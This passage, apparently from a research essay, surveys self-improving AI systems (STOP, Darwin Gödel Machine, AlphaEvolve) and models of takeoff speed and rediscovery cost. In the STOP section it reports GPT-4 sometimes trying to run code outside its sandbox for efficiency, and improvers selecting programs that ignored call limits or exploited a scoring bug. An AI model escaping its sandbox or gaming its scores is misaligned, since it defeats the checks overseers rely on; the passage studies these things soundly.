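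*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* treats the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to invent, because leftover memory and a stated target can only help. That is reasonable if unlearning did little harm and the bound is applied only to the three models tested, with the same number of attempts, and not to the strongest models. With names blocked, the two larger models solved Strassen's task in around 40% of attempts, and the two smaller models almost never did. The larger models still had the algorithm in their weights, so this isn't rediscovery, but it shows that results at 4 or 12 billion parameters poorly predict results at 30 billion. Language models in systems such as AlphaEvolve have also improved on the best known algorithms for some problems, which memory alone cannot explain.

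### Repeating a year of improvements to training

The algorithms most relevant to recursive self-improvement are those that train AI. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce a series of them. It used the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on one machine with eight chips. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three between June 2024 and May 2025. One of their inventions, Muon, is an improved way of adjusting the model's weights that later proved useful for much larger models.

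The contest produced 21 successive records. Zhao and colleagues turned the steps between them into 19 tasks, leaving out one where the gain came entirely from a software update. In each task, an agent starts with the program behind one record and tries to reach the speed of the next. If people cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cuts it to nine, the agent has recovered 50% of the speed-up. Some agents also received an outline of the new code, a description in words or a short paper as hints.

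Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20% of the speed-up on average. The best result, 46%, came from OpenAI's o3-mini with all three kinds of hint. It recovered at least 40% with the code outline alone, but only 12% to 25% with the short paper alone, depending on how it organised its search. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced errors.

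These results weaken the argument that a seed that can read has little left to rediscover. The agents had a correct description of the improvement, written for the same program they were working on, and still failed to reproduce most of the gain. In one task, the new record depended on a software tool that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agents an article explaining the tool, with examples, o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6%.

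Testing took far more computation than in the unlearning experiment. An average run, which was one attempt at a modest improvement, lasted about ten hours on eight chips. At the speed assumed earlier, that is roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding the agent's own computation, or two to three times what the Transformer's published experiments took.

Another experiment comes closer to self-improvement, where there is no human record to return to, because the agent had to continue from its own program. With all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. It then recovered about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started from the human version, and none of the third. Small failures at one step left it with a worse program to start the next one from.

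The four models in these tests, which also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or shortly before, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. With newer models, memorization is again a concern, because the records and their code are public and may be in the training data of models trained after May 2025. Zhao and colleagues could largely set this worry aside because their agents did badly, but a high score would be hard to interpret.

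### Models that have read only old texts

In principle, a model trained only on text from before a certain date cannot reproduce later discoveries from memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The same test would work for algorithms, and unlike unlearning, it wouldn't train the model to avoid anything.

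*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. They suggest testing whether it can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the results in Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but have not yet reported that it has done so.

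They do report a test of programming, which no one in 1930 could have read about in any modern form. Each model in a series of different sizes was given a few short Python programs as examples and 100 tries at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on web text. All their correct answers were one-line programs or slight changes to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

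These failures are poor evidence about whether models can invent, because these models are weak for unrelated reasons. Scanned books contain many misread letters, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary scans learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on versions typed by people. Simple cleaning raises that to 70%. They expect to collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they estimate is enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. The supply of text from before 1931 is fixed, so it may be impossible to match the strongest current models this way.

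Later knowledge also leaks in. Libraries record wrong dates, publishers add modern introductions and footnotes to old books, and modern scanning software can insert present-day facts into the text. The team filtered its texts for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie could still state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and which laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can describe some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Training talkie to converse added further modern influence, because the team used a current AI model to judge its replies.

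Researchers check for leaks by testing the model on events after its data cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions on 2,344 historical events and counts a correct answer about anything after the cutoff as a sign of leakage. If the model also answers questions about earlier events incorrectly, its wrong answers about later ones don't show that the data were clean.

A model's training data can also thin out before its stated cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a model of classical Chinese whose training texts are meant to end in 1840, by measuring how well it predicts accounts of each year. Its predictions start to worsen before 1840 because the court chronicles in its data stop at 1820 and the next ones were not compiled until 1856. Scientific papers appear much sooner than chronicles, but the textbooks that explain them can take years. A model with a cutoff of 1911 might therefore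 learn the physics of the 1890s well but have little data on the work Einstein was building on.

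## Self-improving programs built on trained language models

Removing knowledge from a language model can help measure how hard algorithms are to find, but someone building a self-improving program has no reason to do it. Since 2023 several teams have left the model's knowledge in place and let the model rewrite the code around it. This code, called scaffolding, determines what to ask the model, which tools it can use and what to do with its answers. Scaffolding can be very short, so these programs are small seeds when measured in lines of code, but nearly everything else they need is in the model's weights.

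### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a simple program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself. The researchers scored each improver by how good its solutions to a practice task were on average. If Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and u is the score for improvers, then

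Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(u, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Each new improver carries out the next rewrite, so the process is recursive as far as the scaffolding goes. The language model never changes.

The practice task was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten bits. Each string had a label showing whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones, but the solver wasn't told which positions, and some labels were wrong. When the model rewrote the improver, it received only the improver's code and an outline of how improvers are scored, so it couldn't write a solution to the task into the improver.

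With GPT-4, the original improver scored 61%. The average over five runs was higher after one to three rounds, though a single run could get worse. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improver from the fourth round on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. On one well-known logic problem the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a problem about where to place facilities it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

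Many of GPT-4's ideas were well-known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few solutions and tries to improve each of them. Another was simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to keep the search from getting stuck. GPT-4's training text ended in September 2021, before researchers had published similar ways of using beam search with language models. GPT-4 had learned the methods in training and only had to work out how to apply them to its own calls, which is a much smaller step than inventing them.

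When the improver used weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, its average score fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. For example, it proposed replacing random bits of text in a program, which did little harm to short solutions but broke the longer improver. Some of its improvers returned their input unchanged, which prevented any further improvement. Yet GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% against 61%), because GPT-4 tended to write complicated solutions that ran out of time. A model's initial score was therefore a poor guide to whether it could improve its own scaffolding.

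The scoring function was unreliable even with GPT-4. One solution returned its answers in an array of an unexpected shape, and the function calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on the number of calls, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. In 10,000 proposed rewrites, GPT-4 tried to run code outside the protected environment in 0.42% of cases, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 typically gave efficiency as the reason in its comments.

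Zelikman and colleagues didn't think their system's scaffolding was better than what experts write by hand. Their early experiment used models that are now old, but it directly compared strong and weak starting models in the same loop.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with programming tests. Its starting agent was a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one that could view or overwrite only whole files.

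In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of one of the agent's failures and suggests a general improvement. The agent makes that change to its own code, and the system runs the new version on the tests. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

The system chooses parents at random, giving each agent a weight of

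w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tests the agent passed and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that passes 50% has about ten times the weight of one that passes 20%, if neither has offspring. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, the two have almost the same weight. The system therefore keeps returning to neglected agents, some of which lead to improvements much later. The line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

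One set of tests was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50%, about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to ask a model which attempt was best. The other set, Polyglot, contains programming exercises in several languages. To see what mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

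| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the gain did not require recursion. When the starting agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, although progress soon slowed. Letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points. It also made the changes more reliable: 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 when the starting agent made all the changes. This is evidence that the system got better at improving itself, but the effect is modest. On Polyglot, it is five more tasks out of 50. Luck alone probably doesn't explain that difference, since three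 runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Picking the best of many agents on a small test also exaggerates the improvement. The best agent gained 24 points on the small test but only 16.5 on all of Polyglot, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The choice of language model could matter more than 80 rounds of evolution. The Polyglot agents solved their tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues gave the starting agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 32.0%, better than the evolved agent with o3-mini. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nearly all the benefit of evolution disappeared. On SWE-bench the changes carried over much better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the evolved agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%.

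A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system, estimates that a full run of either system costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Most of this cost is for testing. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agents could rewrite their tools and working methods, but the model's weights, the tests and the rules for the archive stayed fixed. People also wrote the instructions for the model that diagnosed failures, including advice on designing tools and a warning against endless loops. When the run ended, the best agent still performed worse than the leading commercial ones, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether more rounds would have closed the gap.

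Later systems let more of these parts change. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the code that does the task and the code that rewrites it into a single program, so the system can also edit its method of self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well its descendants do. Lenat had similarly found with Eurisko that he could judge a heuristic only by the concepts it produced. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves some of the evaluators as well. One run produces a paper writer and two reviewers, and another produces a prover and a grader. Evolving the evaluators could reduce the need for tests written by people, but rising scores might then show only growing agreement between models, a risk that Zenil and colleagues described.

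### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, mostly improves programs other than itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The first version can be crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
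2. A language model proposes changes to one of them.
3. The scoring function runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail early.
4. Promising programs go into the database.

Two models from Google's Gemini family generate the proposed changes. The smaller one produces many quickly, and the larger one produces fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve uses the same kind of loop as AutoML-Zero, but a language model proposes the changes that AutoML-Zero made at random. AutoML-Zero could test up to 43 trillion programs in a run, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals. The tasks differ, so the ratio isn't a clean measure of the language model's contribution. But because AlphaEvolve needs so few candidates, it can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. Many useful algorithms need tests like that, and a random search has too many candidates to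 run them.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. Many of the results it only matched were probably already the best possible, so there may have been no room for AlphaEvolve to improve on them.

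Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), calls the system's matches with known results rediscoveries. These matches aren't good evidence about rediscovery cost, since the models' training data may have included the known results. The improvements are better evidence that such a system can find something new, because it had no published answer to reproduce.

AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen's method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to use 48. Novikov and colleagues call this the first advance in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to improve a program that searches for multiplication methods, and the improved program found this one.

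AlphaEvolve also helped train the kind of model that it runs on, but this feedback was very weak. According to Google DeepMind, it made one important matrix routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If that means the routine ran 1.23 times as fast, it had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%. At the rates that Ho and Gundlach estimated, with efficiency doubling every 8 to 11 months, the whole field gains 1% every four or five days.

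The company also reported that AlphaEvolve cut the work of speeding up such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, says that Google now regularly uses the tool to design its AI chips. The tool took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. These figures all come from Google, and they describe parts of a system that a computer can test automatically.

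AlphaEvolve can change the marked code and, if the user wishes, parts of its own prompts. The model's weights, the main loop and the scoring function stay fixed during a run. The user typically provides the scoring function, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and writing it can be the hard part. Google DeepMind says that most of the mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that led to valid solutions. Setup time probably depends on whether the problem already has a precise definition.

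### Searching for better ways to train models

Better scaffolding or a faster matrix routine does not change the learning method. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further and searched for changes to the design and training of neural networks. Testing such a change requires training a network, so a search that tests every idea on a full-size network can test very few.

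Their method, Population Evolution, runs five searches side by side on small portions of the training data. GPT-5.5 proposes the changes. When a change works in one search, the system tries it in the other four and reports the results, good or bad, to all five. A change that also helps in at least two of the others goes on to two medium-sized tests. Only changes that pass both reach full-scale training.

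For a small language model with 185 million parameters, Population Evolution's five searches completed 100 rounds each. With the same total computation, five direct searches, which tested everything at full scale, completed only 14 rounds each. Population Evolution found 13 changes that met the criteria for success at full scale, while the direct searches found none. Its best change raised average accuracy by 2.48%, compared with 0.92% for the best direct result. These gains are relative, so a 2.48% gain would raise a score of 50% to about 51.2%.

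A complete search for language models took thousands of GPU-hours. By the earlier estimate, one modern chip could repeat the Transformer's published experiments in about 28 hours. Population Evolution used far more computation for a much smaller advance, even though it could draw on GPT-5.5's knowledge of the Transformer and much of the research that followed. The comparison favors the Transformer, which was an exceptional discovery and whose figure leaves out its inventors' unpublished work. Still, it suggests that finding a new algorithm takes a lot of computation even when the search starts from the known ones.

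Some of the discoveries failed on new problems. In a search for better ways to train a model by trial and reward, the best change raised the number of programming problems solved from about 11 to 15 out of 408, a 32% gain. Peng and colleagues then took the best candidates from larger-scale training and tested them on 632 other problems. The unmodified method solved 23.26% of these, slightly more than the best candidate from Population Evolution (23.10%) or from separate searches (22.94%). Changes to recommendation systems did better on new data, where every Population Evolution design the researchers tested outperformed the original on average.

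The networks that improved in these experiments never replaced GPT-5.5 as the source of new ideas, so the study measures how well a fixed model can do one part of AI research, rather than a process that speeds itself up.

### Whether a seed needs a minimum ability

The ability a seed needs at the start depends on how many tests it can run and how reliable they are. The decline of GPT-3.5 in the Self-Taught Optimizer looks like evidence of a threshold below which a system makes itself worse. But AutoML-Zero made progress with random changes, which take no ability, because it ran trillions of tests and its evaluator could tell small programs apart fairly well.

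The share of accepted changes that are useful depends on both the model's ability and the strictness of the test. Suppose a test passes every real improvement but also passes 5% of useless changes. If one proposal in a hundred is a real improvement, then 10,000 proposals contain 100 good ones, and the test also accepts 495 that do nothing or do harm, so only about 17% of the accepted changes are useful. If a stronger model gets one proposal in five right, the same test accepts 2,000 good changes and 400 bad ones, so 83% are useful. To reach 83%, the weaker system would need a test that passes only about 0.2% of useless changes, which usually means testing each change for much longer.

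Keeping old versions also reduces how capable a seed must be. The Self-Taught Optimizer held only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite damaged all the later ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine could return to earlier versions in its archive, and without the archive it made almost no progress on either set of tests. An archive might have rescued some of the GPT-3.5 runs. Zelikman and colleagues thought better scaffolding and a bigger budget might make up for some of a weaker model's limitations.

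These systems still depend on the trained model. AlphaEvolve does better as its language model improves, and on Polyglot, switching to a different model improved results more than a whole run of self-improvement did. Without the weights, the scaffolding would have no model to call, and the seed would go back to proposing changes at random. These systems are good evidence that a short program can improve itself usefully when it has a capable model and a reliable test, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such a program could produce the capable model. Working out how far the gains can compound requires growth models.

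### The case for improving people and AI together

Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should not rush to remove people from the process of improving AI. They distinguish five things a system might learn to change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code. Systems already change some of these, but Weston and Foerster regard full recursive self-improvement as still theoretical.

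One proposal is "co-improvement", in which AI systems learn to do research with people and both get better at it. To improve research rather than produce more papers, developers would measure how well a system helps to choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors, and then train it to do these better, much as they have trained models to write code.

Weston and Foerster think this would be faster than full automation, as well as safer. Major advances in AI have often combined new data with new methods, such as a large collection of labelled images and a network that could learn from it. People found these combinations only after many smaller results and dead ends. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they should find the next advance sooner than either would alone.

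The systems above give this some support. People chose the problems for AlphaEvolve and worked out how to score them, and Lenat worked with Eurisko in a similar way in 1981. But Weston and Foerster report no experiment that compares a team of people and AI with a fully automated one, and they expect AI to overtake people at more and more of the work. Once it does, waiting for a person to read and approve each result could become the slowest step.

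Their argument about safety doesn't depend on speed. A system that improves itself towards a badly chosen goal may get very good at the wrong thing, as the Self-Taught Optimizer did on a small scale when it reported an accuracy of 1,000%. People who take part in every step have more chances to notice this and change the goal, even if their involvement slows the work down.

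## Rediscovery cost in models of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, whether people or AI systems do the research. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. In his 2013 report, he urged people who disagreed about it to write down curves relating effort to results, so that historical evidence could rule some out. Economists and AI researchers have since written several. The simplest also gives a rough, though counterintuitive, estimate of how long a small seed would take to catch up with today's software.

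### The return on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows by itself if the average is more than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

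The timing of the neutrons mattered as much as the average number each one produced. About 0.6% of them came out late, and without these the reaction would have died out. If each neutron had produced an average of 1.0006 immediate neutrons, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its software at once will advance faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory, even if both gain equally from each improvement.

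Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI. He places an "intelligence combustion" between the fizzle and the explosion described earlier. In this scenario, AI progress draws on the whole world economy, each system contributes at most a tiny part of that progress, and growth speeds up gradually. He leans towards the explosion, but gives no figure for the return.

### How the standard model works

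In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two AI researchers.

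If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

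The returns to research, r, put this into one number. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency doubles r times, so efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because the same computers now run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the work by the workforce gives

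time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The two cases with the papers have r values of about 0.63 and 1.71.

The formula assumes that the number of computers never changes, that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, and that r stays constant.

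### A worked illustration

The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose AI systems already do all the research, and the next doubling of efficiency will take three months. Compare that with a seed that starts 20 doublings below today's level, or about a million times less efficient, and has to rediscover everything in between on the same computers.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
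| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.89 times | 1.35 times |
| Next ten doublings from today's level | 19 months | 13 years |
| The seed's first doubling | 2.5 years | 6 hours |
| The seed's whole climb to today's level | 21 years | under 9 months |

The value of r that gives the faster takeoff also gives the much slower seed, because both columns assume that a doubling takes three months at today's level. If progress speeds up from here, it must have been slower before.

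The amount of work each doubling takes explains why. Suppose today's computers can run a million AI researchers, but could run only one at the seed's level. The seed's next doubling also takes less work, because it hasn't yet made the easy discoveries. With an r of 0.7, the work falls by a factor of 2.7 for each doubling further back, while the workforce only halves, so the lone researcher finishes its next doubling sooner than the million would finish theirs. With an r of 1.2, the work falls by a factor of less than 1.8, so the lone researcher takes longer.

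In the model, a fast takeoff can follow a long recovery. With an r of 1.2, the seed would progress slowly for two decades and then make a thousandfold gain in 19 months. With an r of 0.7, it would catch up within a year but take 13 years to make the next thousandfold gain. An early burst of self-improvement in a small program could therefore be a poor predictor of later progress.

### Why reading removes most of the delay

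Developers have little reason to wait 21 years for a seed to rediscover published work. If the seed got the first 18 of the 20 doublings by reading, the last two would take about seven months with an r of 1.2, or four months with an r of 0.7.

An AI that can read about an algorithm still has to do some work to reproduce it, since even agents given detailed hints recovered less than half of the speed-up in the speedrunning benchmark. A seed that can read would also probably need a trained language model, so it would start near the level of today's AI.

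In the model, how a seed catches up does not affect how fast it advances afterward, because a system that read about every known algorithm is as efficient as one that rediscovered them all.

### Where the model fails for a very weak seed

The model gives absurd answers if the seed is inefficient enough. With an r of 0.7, a seed a trillion times less efficient than today's software would catch up in under nine months, because its early doublings would take almost no time. With an r of 1.2, the same seed would need about 230 years. No one has measured r over a range nearly that wide, and the estimates come from researchers who were already highly capable.

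A more basic problem is the assumption that research effort is proportional to efficiency. A program with a millionth of the efficiency may do no research at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that the simple model combines. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, the tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another.

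Unlike an AI inside a company, an isolated seed has no people to do what it can't. If it lacks one essential skill, such as recognising which discoveries are worth keeping, it may make no progress, however efficiently it does the rest. Lenat regularly went through Eurisko's results to decide which were worth keeping.

Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement could take off in a system far less capable than Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight but needed an enormous number of tries, while human researchers have foresight but can try far fewer designs. An AI might fall between the two and still succeed because it could use each improvement in its next search, whereas natural selection never used the intelligence of early humans to choose the next mutation.

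He also describes a less favourable possibility. An AI might make no headway in improving itself until it could do computer science about as well as people, just as mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Until then, people would have to make all the improvements. As an upper limit on the ability needed, he suggests a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, able to explore many lines of research at once. If that system couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess, which he said he based mostly on ignorance, was somewhere in the middle, well above an improved optimising compiler or evolutionary search.

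If there is such a threshold, a very weak seed makes some early gains and then stalls, as AM did, and the process that takes 21 years in the table might never finish. The formula is a reasonable guide only for a seed that can already do every necessary kind of research, even if slowly.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Forethought collected such estimates in its March 2025 study, most of them from Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints), 1.6 for how much data a system needs to learn from trial and reward, and 3.5 for programs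 that solve logic puzzles.

The study also includes a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. For very large problems, the typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of around 4. This estimate measures research effort by counting everyone with a programming job or a computing degree, and Forethought gives it little weight.

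These figures come from a period in which computers were also improving fast, and none of them measures AI research as a whole. Forethought's follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), adjusts the image-recognition figure step by step:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
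| Later training, prompts and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above the threshold of 1, and several of the steps are guesses. Without the first adjustment, for example, r would already be below 0.9 before the last step. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which puts the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%.

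The adjustment for hardware has some independent support. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain in efficiency appears only when developers train with more computation. If so, part of the apparent return to research came from larger computers and would disappear if the stock of hardware were fixed.

### How fast the simulations run

Forethought's August study starts from the moment when AI can do all the research at an AI company. In its scenario, the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking by 900, but Forethought assumes software progress becomes only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because the company still has the same computers for experiments and many researchers working at once get in each other's way. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled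 every three months, so a typical run starts with a doubling time of about 11 days.

That three-month figure is shorter than most measured doubling times for training efficiency because it also includes gains in ability. If an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would, it counts as one doubling.

The study also allows for the diminishing value of extra researchers. If doubling the workforce at one moment doubles the pace of research p times, each doubling of efficiency takes

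2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. The earlier formula is the case in which p equals 1. Forethought's median is 0.3, which makes changes in speed much more gradual. The table repeats the illustration with that value, again starting from a three-month doubling.

| With p = 0.3 | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Next ten doublings from today's level | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| The seed's climb to today's level | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |

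The reversal remains but is much smaller. A seed with few researchers loses less than before, because the researchers it lacks would have contributed less. The original 21 years and 9 months therefore depend heavily on the assumption that extra researchers are never wasted.

In the full simulations, r falls to zero as software approaches the best that is physically possible. Forethought places that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research system. It got this range by comparing the computation in a human upbringing, about 10²⁴ FLOP, with an assumed 10²⁸ FLOP to train the AI, and adding guesses about how far a learning system could surpass the brain.

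The simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years of progress. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here includes the usual contribution from increased computing power. Since the simulations hold computing power fixed, all the progress has to come from software, and three years of progress takes six years' worth of software improvement.

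Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. In a version of the model where AI speeds up research gradually before taking it over, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though that version also uses higher values for r and for the distance to the limit. Thirty years of progress in one year appears only with a radically new approach to AI.

Progress can also be fast without accelerating. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in the first ten months, according to the March study. Under the definition used here, a takeoff that starts quickly enough could finish in about a year even if it slows throughout.

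The simulated systems begin with all existing software, so the results include no rediscovery cost. They would apply to a small seed only after it had caught up with that software.

### Whether experiments need more computers

The most serious objection to these takeoff models is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training AI models, and a million extra researchers sharing the same computers can't run a million extra tests. If testing limits the rate of progress, faster thinking would increase it very little.

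Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as computation. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computation, perhaps through better-designed experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much thinking there is. If it is zero, neither input can replace the other, and the two are useful only in a fixed ratio.

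*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies increased their computation per employee so much that salaries took up a smaller share of spending. This suggests that computation can replace researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, far above 1.

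Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computation. As the leading models grew, the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than salaries, yet the share of spending on salaries fell. By this measure, companies can't easily substitute between labor and experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

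The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is above 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible whenever r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier to find that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

Forethought's simulations use the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1. More thinking then always helps, but less than it would if computation grew too. Suppose computation counts for two thirds of research input and r is 2.4 when both inputs grow. If only thinking grows, r falls to 0.8, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

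Neither estimate deserves much confidence, since the data consist of only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data show very little about how companies would respond if it did. They acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

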